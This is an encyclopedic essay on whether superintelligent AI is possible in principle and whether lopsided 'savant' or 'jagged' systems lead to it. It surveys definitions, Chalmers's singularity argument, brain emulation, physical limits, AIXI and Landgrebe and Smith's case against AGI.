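# Whether Superintelligent General AI Is Possible in Principle, and Whether Savant-Like Systems Are the Road to It

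## The two questions and the terms they use

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed superintelligent machines since at least the 1960s, and two questions recur. The first is whether anything in logic, mathematics or physics makes such a machine impossible. The second is how AI would reach superintelligence. Many writers expect AI to match an ordinary person at more or less everything before it surpasses people. Others expect machines that are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, either permanently or until they catch up on the remaining tasks.

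The two questions are easy to confuse because an explanation of the term "superintelligence" can include a theory of how it would arise. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls one such theory the "Standard View": human-level AI will come first and then rapidly produce superintelligence through recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, rejects that order of events. A short glossary in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) follows the Standard View, explaining that superintelligence could emerge if human-level AI undergoes recursive self-improvement.

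Yet any answer to one question is compatible with any answer to the other. If superintelligence is possible, machines might reach it through an even, human-like stage, or without ever resembling a person. If it is impossible, machines might level off at about human ability in everything, or they might stay lopsided forever, excelling at chess and protein chemistry but failing at something a child can do. A proof that physics permits superintelligence would not show which route machines would take to it, and the lopsidedness of existing systems does not show that their gaps are permanent.

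Schneider's own position illustrates the point. She holds that superintelligence could arrive without a human-like stage and also that it may never arrive. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, also allows that it may never arrive, but he makes a firmer claim about order. He argues that extraordinarily capable software for biotechnology must exist before superintelligence does, because a superintelligence needs that skill as a component. This premise implies only that the skill cannot arrive later than the superintelligence. The two could arrive together if a single round of training produced that skill along with many others. To show that the skill must come first, Sotos would need evidence about how developers build such systems.

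The two questions overlap in one place. Schneider mentions reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality as areas where AI might always remain deficient. If machines were unable in principle to reason well in one of these areas, that limit would rule out superintelligent general AI. It would also bear on the question of the route, because any machine far ahead of people elsewhere would be permanently lopsided.

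### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs one task or a small range of tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that such systems do their specific job "at human levels or better", and gives the chess computer Deep Blue as a prime example. "Narrow" therefore refers to the range of tasks a system performs, not how well it performs them.

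*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. It reports that Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. In its most useful current sense, an AGI is a system about as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this meaning, with the median human as the standard.

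Other writers use a different human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. The Levels of AGI scheme, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, compares systems with skilled adults. It grades performance separately from generality, so the Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as a "virtuoso" narrow system. Burnell and colleagues propose sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education and plotting where a system ranks among them on each of ten faculties, from perception to social cognition. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) objects to using humans as the standard at all. It argues that a machine of exactly human level would fail to multiply 317 by 913, as most people do, and that humans are not general intelligences.

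Strict AGI is Schneider's term for an AI that matches a normal human in every cognitive ability, with no large surpluses or deficits. Plain AGI only has to be at least as good as a typical person at most tasks, and it can be far better. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, so it would not be strict AGI. Much of the disagreement over whether "AGI comes first" depends on which definition is used. If AGI means plain AGI, the claim is close to trivial, because any system that improves gradually towards superintelligence will at some point be at least as good as a typical person at most things. If it means strict AGI, the claim is a substantial prediction, and Schneider thinks it is false because designers have no reason to hold back a superhuman skill to fit a definition.

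The idea of superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the now standard definition, in which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Good compares the machine with the cleverest person at every activity, so a single human task that machines could never master would make his machine impossible. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows some exceptions but does not specify how many. Sotos, who uses Bostrom's definition, draws a superintelligence that fails to exceed humans in three of twenty domains.

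Some recent authors set different thresholds. Genewein and colleagues require a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper, uses "supercompetent" for an AI that is more competent than every human in every productive domain, and "minimal AGI" for one whose abilities some mix of humans could match on average. An argument that AI can meet one of these thresholds may well not show that it can meet another.

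### "Savant" and "jagged"

Sotos calls a computing system a savant if it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator qualifies, and so does a program that predicts how proteins fold. Schneider applies the word to broader systems, chatbots such as ChatGPT. These handle text, images and speech on almost any topic and can draw on much of the internet in seconds, but they also fabricate answers and flatter their users in ways that most adults do not. She counts them as general intelligences, though not as strict AGIs.

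Both kinds fit a common definition: a savant system is far above humans in one or more domains and clearly below them in others. But the difference in breadth matters a lot for the question of route. A calculator is not a step toward superintelligence, whereas a system that already works across many subjects might become superintelligent if its deficits shrank. Such a system can also be an AGI in the floor sense, provided its deficits lie outside the "most tasks" that definition covers.

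The word comes from medicine. Straus (2014), in *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, found the earliest use of "idiot savant" known to him in an 1870 text by the physician Édouard Séguin; the psychological researcher Darold Treffert later coined "savant syndrome". In current psychology, as *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* explains, the label means that a person with a developmental condition has a talent far above their own general level, and only "prodigious" savants exceed the general population. (Machine savants, by contrast, earn the name by exceeding other people's level.)

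Many autistic people object to the label "savant". One reason is the stereotype that all autistic people are savants. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant* puts the share with exceptional abilities at 10 to 30 per cent. Straus also objects that the label treats a skill as a marvel that exists in spite of a defect. He holds that autism itself enables the skill, and prefers the phrase "autistic people who are good at things".

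The term "jagged" is much newer. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors, who ran a field experiment with management consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier". According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick pointed out the earlier paper in a reply, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

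The phrase had shifted slightly in meaning, from the boundary of what AI can usefully do for a worker to the model's own profile of abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure jaggedness in the later sense. It expresses a model's score on each task as a distance above or below the human average, in human standard deviations, and caps extreme values. The jaggedness index is the spread of the resulting numbers. A model that is equally far above the human average on every task, or equally far below it, scores zero and counts as smooth. The index therefore measures unevenness relative to human abilities, which are themselves uneven.

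### Four strengths of "possible"

The weakest sense of "possible" is logical consistency, which requires only that the machine's description contain no contradiction. Genewein and colleagues discuss an idealised agent called AIXI that is possible in this sense. By definition, it achieves the highest score any agent can on the Legg-Hutter measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. AIXI is mathematically well defined, but no algorithm can compute what it would do.

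In a stronger sense, a machine is possible only if the laws of physics allow it. AIXI is impossible in this sense if, as most researchers assume, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could simulate any finite physical process. Genewein and colleagues note that the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed otherwise. Physics also limits any thinking machine through the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, and the amount of information that a finite region can hold. No machine can be omniscient, but a physical limit rules out superintelligence only if it keeps every machine below the level of ability in the definition.

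Computability with realistic resources is a stronger requirement still. Algorithms exist that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal step in ability. Such a program is consistent with the laws of nature but useless in practice. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, applies here. However, its limits often concern the worst case, and approximate methods may do well on the cases people care about.

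The most demanding sense of "possible" is that human engineers can develop the machine. Even if an efficient program exists, people might never find it, or developing it might take experiments that nobody will pay for.

"Possible in principle" means only that logic, mathematics and physical law allow superintelligence, whatever the cost or date. A working machine would show that it is possible at all four levels, and a contradiction in the concept would rule it out at all of them. The failure of a research programme shows little about what physics allows, and a proof that physics allows superintelligence does not establish when it will arrive. Whether savant-like systems are the route to it is almost entirely a question for the two practical levels, because the order in which machines acquire skills depends on which methods people find and what those methods cost.

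### Two systems in five domains

Suppose a typical human scores 100 in each of five domains. System A scores 500 in one of them and 60 in the other four. System B scores 130 in all five. Which system is more intelligent depends on how we combine the scores.

| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 148 | 130 |
| Geometric mean | 92 | 130 |
| Harmonic mean | 73 | 130 |
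| Minimum | 60 | 130 |

A wins by the ordinary average and loses by every other measure in the table. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, explains this by compensability, the degree to which a strength may offset a weakness. His formula raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 the result is the arithmetic mean, which allows full compensation. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* falls without limit, only the weakest score counts. In the example, A stays ahead until *p* drops to about 0.76.

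The choice of mean also makes a large difference with real data. Fourati compared the means using the domain scores from *A Definition of AGI*, on which the 2025 model GPT-5 had an arithmetic mean of 58 per cent. Its geometric mean was 16 per cent and its harmonic mean about zero, because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati does not recommend using the minimum score as the measure, since it does not rise until the weakest domain improves. The scale in that study also stops at 100, so performance above that level adds nothing to the score. Under the same ceiling, A's arithmetic mean would be 68 and B's 100.

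Even the arithmetic mean depends on how the domains are divided. Splitting each of A's four weak domains in two, with every score unchanged, lowers A's average over the nine domains to about 109, below B's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue on similar grounds that any single number for general intelligence is arbitrary. The example supports them on overall rankings, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, which requires no averaging. B exceeds the typical human in every domain and so comes out ahead under any weighting, although a finer list might reveal a sub-skill at which B scores below 100.

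B is not necessarily a superintelligence, because a score of 130 may not "greatly" exceed 100, and the best human in a domain may score higher than 130. A is a savant system, but nothing in its profile prevents it from improving. A machine could start at 20 in every domain, pass through 300, 50, 50, 50 and 50, which averages to the human level of exactly 100, and go on to reach 500 in all five without ever having a human-like profile.

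## The case that nothing in principle rules out superintelligence

It is easy to describe a machine that scores 500 in all five domains, but whether any physical system could earn those scores is a separate question. The usual argument that one could starts from the human brain, which is a physical system with general intelligence. If some other physical system can do what a brain does, and if human intelligence is not already the highest physically possible, then a machine much more intelligent than people is possible.

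### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set this reasoning out as premises and a conclusion, so that a sceptic would have to say which premise fails. In his terms, AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

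1. AI will arrive within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. If AI arrives, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ arrives, AI++ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive within a few centuries, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest could each be one. A law of nature that made AI impossible would not be a defeater, because then nobody would have the ability. If "defeater" covered everything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive unless there are defeaters would be trivially true.

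The premises assume that one can rank systems by intelligence. For readers who doubt this, Chalmers offers a version that needs only two things: some specific ability, such as programming, that helps a system create others with more of that ability, and other abilities that increase along with it. He concedes that it is an open question which abilities would increase together in machines.

All this is a forecast. Possibility in principle is a weaker claim, and a worldwide ban on AI research would not count against it. Nor does it require the step from AI+ to AI++, which relies on recursive improvement, because whether a system far above human level is physically possible doesn't depend on who or what designs it. That leaves two claims, one about reaching human level and one about how far above it intelligence can go. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse sets a much higher standard than Bostrom's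 "greatly exceeds", so an argument might meet Bostrom's standard but not Chalmers's.

### Reproducing what a brain does

Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI relies on emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He holds that the brain is a machine, as every other organ appears to be. By "machine" he means a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, so people will eventually be able to emulate the brain. The emulation would be AI because it would behave approximately as a person does.

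Chalmers's later paper *The Singularity: A Reply* answers 26 commentaries and adds a rough schedule for brain simulation. He guesses that by 2100 scientists will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their changing connections very well. He allows another century for simulating whatever else inside neurons matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings. Some commentators object that intelligence depends on a body and a culture. Chalmers replies that engineers can supply both, either by giving the AI a robot body and intelligent company or by simulating the environment along with the brain.

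The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulation might behave like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour. Bostrom likewise defines superintelligence by performance. By either standard, a machine that reasoned better than every scientist would be a superintelligence even if nothing inside it understood the science.

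Roger Penrose's view that thinking relies on quantum processes no computer can reproduce is harder to dismiss. Chalmers points out that an artificial device might exploit the same processes, so Penrose's view would rule out only a purely computational intelligence. But most of the reasons for expecting machines to surpass people concern programs, which anyone can copy exactly and run faster on better hardware. A device that depended on delicate quantum states, which in general cannot be copied, might match a brain without either advantage.

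That leaves the possibility that something nonphysical helps to steer the brain, and that nobody could emulate or build it. Chalmers grants that human-level AI may be impossible in that case. He sees little evidence for this strong form of dualism but does not regard the matter as settled. The gap in the argument is narrow, because the nonphysical element would have to change what people do. If it had no effect on behaviour, an emulation would perform just as well without it.

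### What evolution shows

Chalmers also argues that since natural selection produced human-level intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec had drawn a comparison with flight, noting that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that human-level intelligence cannot be extremely hard to produce because evolution produced it. Such intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so the fact that humans evolved does not by itself show which case is true.

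This selection effect weakens the argument as a guide to how difficult intelligence is to produce, but the argument still proves that producing it is possible, because intelligence did arise, however unlikely that was. The effect doesn't apply to emulation, since copying a brain does not require repeating the luck that produced it.

How much the effect matters for difficulty depends on an unsettled question about what observers may infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading answers with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. One of these people learns that her room is among the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the observers of her kind. Heads and tails start out equally likely, but her room number makes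 heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has a low number on heads and only one person in a hundred does on tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and her room number brings the odds back to even.

In the planetary example, the self-indication assumption favours easy intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Some people will take that as a reason to distrust the assumption. The self-sampling assumption does not favour easy intelligence in this way, so anyone who prefers it has to look for evidence in features of Earth's history that observers were not bound to find.

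Convergent evolution is evidence against the idea that getting from primitive nervous systems to complex ones takes extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities independently. These abilities count as evidence because human existence did not require them. But this evidence does not cover the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence, and octopus brains may work in a way that does not scale up.

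The timing of human evolution also supports this case. A step is "hard" if it would on average take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*, so a long series of hard steps would usually finish near the end of that period. Humans appeared with about a fifth of it left. With seven hard steps, by the economist Robin Hanson's calculation, only 21 per cent of planets that produce intelligence would produce it so early (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). With twenty steps, the figure would be about 1 per cent. Human evolution may therefore have depended on a few very lucky steps, but probably not on hundreds.

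Rerunning evolution on a computer is a far less promising route. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. A century of progress at the pace they assume would multiply that by about 10¹⁵, reaching only the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of natural selection's waste, but it is unclear whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. In his reply, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation.

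### Why people are unlikely to be the ceiling

A perfect copy of a human brain is only as intelligent as a human, and Chalmers accepts that making the copy more accurate will not make it smarter. His case for AI+ instead relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve. A programmer can revise a program, and a developer can refine a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Even if engineers proved unable to improve these methods past human level, that would not show that AI+ is impossible. To deny that AI+ is possible at all, a sceptic has to hold that people are already about as intelligent as any system can be. Chalmers would find it surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit such an upper bound.

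Genewein and colleagues give more specific reasons. They list advantages that digital systems have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. Digital systems can take in and put out information faster; current language models can process several books in seconds. More computing power speeds up their internal processing, and their working memory can be far larger than a person's. They can move to a better computer. They can also be copied exactly, including everything they have learned, and the copies can pool their experience by sharing records of it or raw learning signals.

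An emulated brain would have the full range of human abilities because it would reproduce a human brain. At a thousand times normal speed, it could do 38 years of thinking in two weeks, about a whole career's worth. Its owner could also run a thousand copies, each trained in a different field. Even if no copy ever had an idea beyond a human being, together they would outperform any single person on almost every problem that more thought can help solve.

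Whether that counts as superintelligence depends on the definition. It plausibly does on Bostrom's, but Chalmers does not count a system as more intelligent if speed is the only relevant change. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, is stricter, and requires of AI+ that nobody could obtain it just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. His example of a limit that extra speed would not remove is the human habit of dividing reality into an inner self and an outer world. He blames this habit for the stalemate over the mind–body problem and thinks a machine without human biology could escape it. By Shanahan's standard, the thousand emulations are only a very productive human society. That is a reasonable way to use the word "intelligence", but such a society would still outperform people at a great many things.

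In some single domains, existing systems already show that human ability is not a ceiling. Chess programs outplay every human, and the recent AI results that Genewein and colleagues mention include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum speed-ups that human mathematicians had left open. These results do not show that one system can exceed people in all domains at once, so it matters that an emulation would start with the full range of human abilities.

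Digital systems have drawbacks too. Analog hardware could in principle use less energy. N. Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people form deep, compressed models of the world because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines with fast input and output may never need to develop such models. If he is right, fast input and output, one of the listed advantages, could hold machines back. This would not affect an emulation, which would inherit the human models.

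### The energy budget of a brain

Physics offers another way to ask how much room there is above the brain. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that a system must release into its surroundings when it erases one bit of information: Boltzmann's constant, times the absolute temperature, times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

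A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain could in theory erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second if it spent all its energy on erasure and wasted none.

How much computing a brain does is much less certain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes an investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy in which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. In the full report, he starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, each of which receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 floating-point operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under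 10 per cent.

The 10¹⁵ figure is in operations and the 7 × 10²¹ figure is in erasures, so their ratio doesn't show that a 20-watt machine could be seven million times better than a brain. An operation is a piece of arithmetic, an erasure is a loss of information, and the number of bits erased per operation depends on the hardware. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result and discards the inputs erases at least 8 bits. Current multiplier designs erase at least 512 when the intermediate steps are counted.

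| Quantity | Rate per second | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's plausible range for matching a brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | operations |
| Landauer's limit at 20 watts and 310 kelvin | 7 × 10²¹ | bit erasures |
| The same limit at 8 erasures per operation | 9 × 10²⁰ | 8-bit operations |
| The same limit at 512 erasures per operation | 10¹⁹ | 8-bit multiplications |

Even this conversion works only for computers that do ordinary arithmetic. In theory, a machine can calculate while erasing almost nothing if it keeps enough information at each step to run the calculation backwards. A brain may also not do anything like floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the mortar in the old one, which doesn't work if the old bridge is steel. Several of the experts he consulted still expected that matching a brain would take far fewer operations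 than the number of bits it erases, but they based this more on the wastefulness of biological hardware than on Landauer's principle.

The arithmetic does show that Landauer's limit does not cap machines at the human level. The limit restricts computing per unit of energy, and a machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A 20-megawatt computer at the same temperature has a million times the energy budget. Current hardware is nowhere near the limit; the V100, a graphics chip, uses about a billion times the one-bit minimum on each operation, according to Open Philanthropy's report. Even so, by 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer's 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second already exceeded Carlsmith's whole plausible range. Matching a brain would also take enough memory and fast enough connections, as well as software that nobody had then.

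### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

Comparisons with the brain leave open what "more intelligent" means for a system quite unlike a person. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent, π, is the rule a system follows to choose its next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a task and the world it takes place in; it receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

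K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while most long random strings have no short description. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. A weighting is needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. This one rewards agents that assume simple patterns. On an intelligence test, likewise, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

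The sum, Υ, is the agent's intelligence, and it heavily favours breadth. Deep Blue collects a high reward at chess and little elsewhere, so its score is very low, below that of a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. *Universal Intelligence* gives no score for humans. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and the paper raises the possibility that people would not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms.

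AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment μ as one it might be in, gives each an initial probability based on the same factor, 2^(−K(μ)), and updates these probabilities as observations come in. At each turn it considers every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. A specialist can still beat AIXI at a particular task, but no agent has a higher weighted average.

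AIXI is incomputable because no program can compute K for every environment, so real programs can only approach it from below. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, see the current practice of training large networks to predict text as a way of compressing data with limited resources, and say that adding planning to the predictor would follow AIXI's recipe. But they call the arguments for pushing current methods all the way to superintelligence "neither complete nor conclusive".

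AIXI's main contribution to the question of possibility is to show that intelligence can be defined exactly, without reference to people, and that intelligence so defined has a maximum no agent exceeds. It does not prove that any attainable machine lies far above the human level. A finite machine can handle only a tiny part of AIXI's infinite list of hypotheses, and the theory does not settle how intelligent a machine of a given size could be. AIXI's measure of intelligence also averages performance over a set of tasks that includes endless worlds nobody will ever encounter, so a system could raise its score without getting any better at medicine or law. Restricting the set to tasks people care about would fix this, but Genewein and colleagues note that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. The case for an attainable superintelligence therefore has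 to rest on arguments from brains and digital hardware.

### Limits on any superintelligence

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) states that no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. The second limit follows from the first under the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical process can. Quantum computers can factor large numbers much faster than ordinary ones, but if the thesis is true, no hardware can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it eventually stops.

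Genewein and colleagues add several more limits. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a machine with parts on opposite sides of the Earth would need at least 67 milliseconds to send a signal between them along the surface. The worst-case limits from complexity theory also apply, and the finite precision of measurements restricts what anyone can predict or control.

Experiments may be a tighter constraint in practice, because many of them depend on processes that run in real time, such as cells dividing or patients recovering. A fast thinker has to wait for the results unless it can simulate them accurately. If a drug takes ten years to develop and eight of those are spent waiting for trials, infinitely fast thinking would still leave eight years. This is a problem for the threshold Genewein and colleagues suggest, which is that a superintelligence should do the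 work of enormous groups of experts in a tenth of the time or less. A machine that could not replace the trials with simulations could not meet that threshold for such a drug, so the task would have to be one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

All of these limits apply to people too, and nobody has shown that any of them stops machines at about the human level. They restrict what a superintelligence could accomplish, but they are too general to settle specific cases. Genewein and colleagues give the example of "curing" ageing, which cannot be shown to be possible or impossible from the known limits alone.

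### No date, method or cost

The case that superintelligence is possible in principle is strong. Someone could reject it by holding that behaviour depends partly on something nonphysical that nothing we build could reproduce, or that the highest intelligence nature allows happens to be close to that of humans, whose brains run on about 20 watts. Both views are coherent, but there is little evidence for either. The conclusion is less secure for Chalmers's AI++, which would be as far above a person as a person is above a mouse, because even thousands of fast human-level minds might not reach that level.

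The argument does not establish when superintelligence might arrive. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later withdrew. When Chalmers made the formal case in 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

The argument also doesn't show how to build such a system or how much computing that would take. The brain proves that at least one workable design exists, but its existence doesn't tell us which of its features matter or how to build them into something else. Carlsmith's figures are for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computing than using it once. Evolution is the only method known to have produced human-level intelligence from scratch, and by Shulman and Bostrom's upper estimate, rerunning it in one year would need 10⁴⁴ operations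 per second.

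## The case that general machine intelligence cannot be built

The argument from the brain assumes that if a brain can produce intelligence, people could build a machine that does so too. Several critics have tried to show mathematically that such a machine cannot be built. One argument comes from the theory of complex systems, another from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and a more recent one from the study of how much computing a problem requires. All of them concern human-level ability, so a sound one would also rule out superintelligent computers, but not narrow systems such as chess programs.

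### Minds as systems nobody can model

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. *In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a symposium on the book, notes that it came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the same conclusion against later replies in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

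Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument roughly like this:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system.
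5. So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, let alone a higher one.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, in contrast to "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. In their view, faster hardware would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained.

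The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one history of it for long enough gives the same average as looking across all its possible histories. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X],

where the left side is the average over time in a single history and E[X] is the average over all histories. In an idealised bottle of water at rest, each molecule eventually visits every part of the bottle equally, so the path of one molecule shows how all of them are spread. Heating or shaking the bottle destroys this property.

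Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14 per cent of players are ahead, and a few of them have won enough to pull up the average.

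Training a machine learning model reduces its average error on past examples. Low error on those examples reliably predicts later performance only if the later examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and the human environment are non-ergodic, and that what a system encounters after training will therefore always differ from what it trained on. If they are right, good test results cannot guarantee that a system will perform well in the future.

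### Their answers to the usual replies

Defenders of AI often cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorems don't show that training on finite data would ever find that network. The theorems also assume a fixed function on a fixed range of inputs, and in an open, changing world there may be no such function. They are right that the theorems cannot settle whether general machine intelligence is possible, since a skill that a network can represent may not be one it can learn.

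Another reply relies on a conjecture from physics, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, and he introduced the universal quantum computer to make this work for quantum systems. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer could simulate it.

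Landgrebe and Smith call themselves materialists, but they object that the principle is unproven. They also argue that the simulation needs information nobody can get: the Hamiltonian and initial quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast an open environment.

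The demand for an exact quantum state is excessive. Heat constantly jostles the particles in a brain, yet people can still do arithmetic, so their abilities cannot depend on the precise state of each particle. Chalmers's emulation has to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour, although nobody yet knows how much detail that takes. The remark about a single history does not rule out such an emulation either. A simulated person would not need to forecast the world any better than a real one does. A human life is one history of a brain coping with new situations, and a machine that produced another such history would have human-level intelligence.

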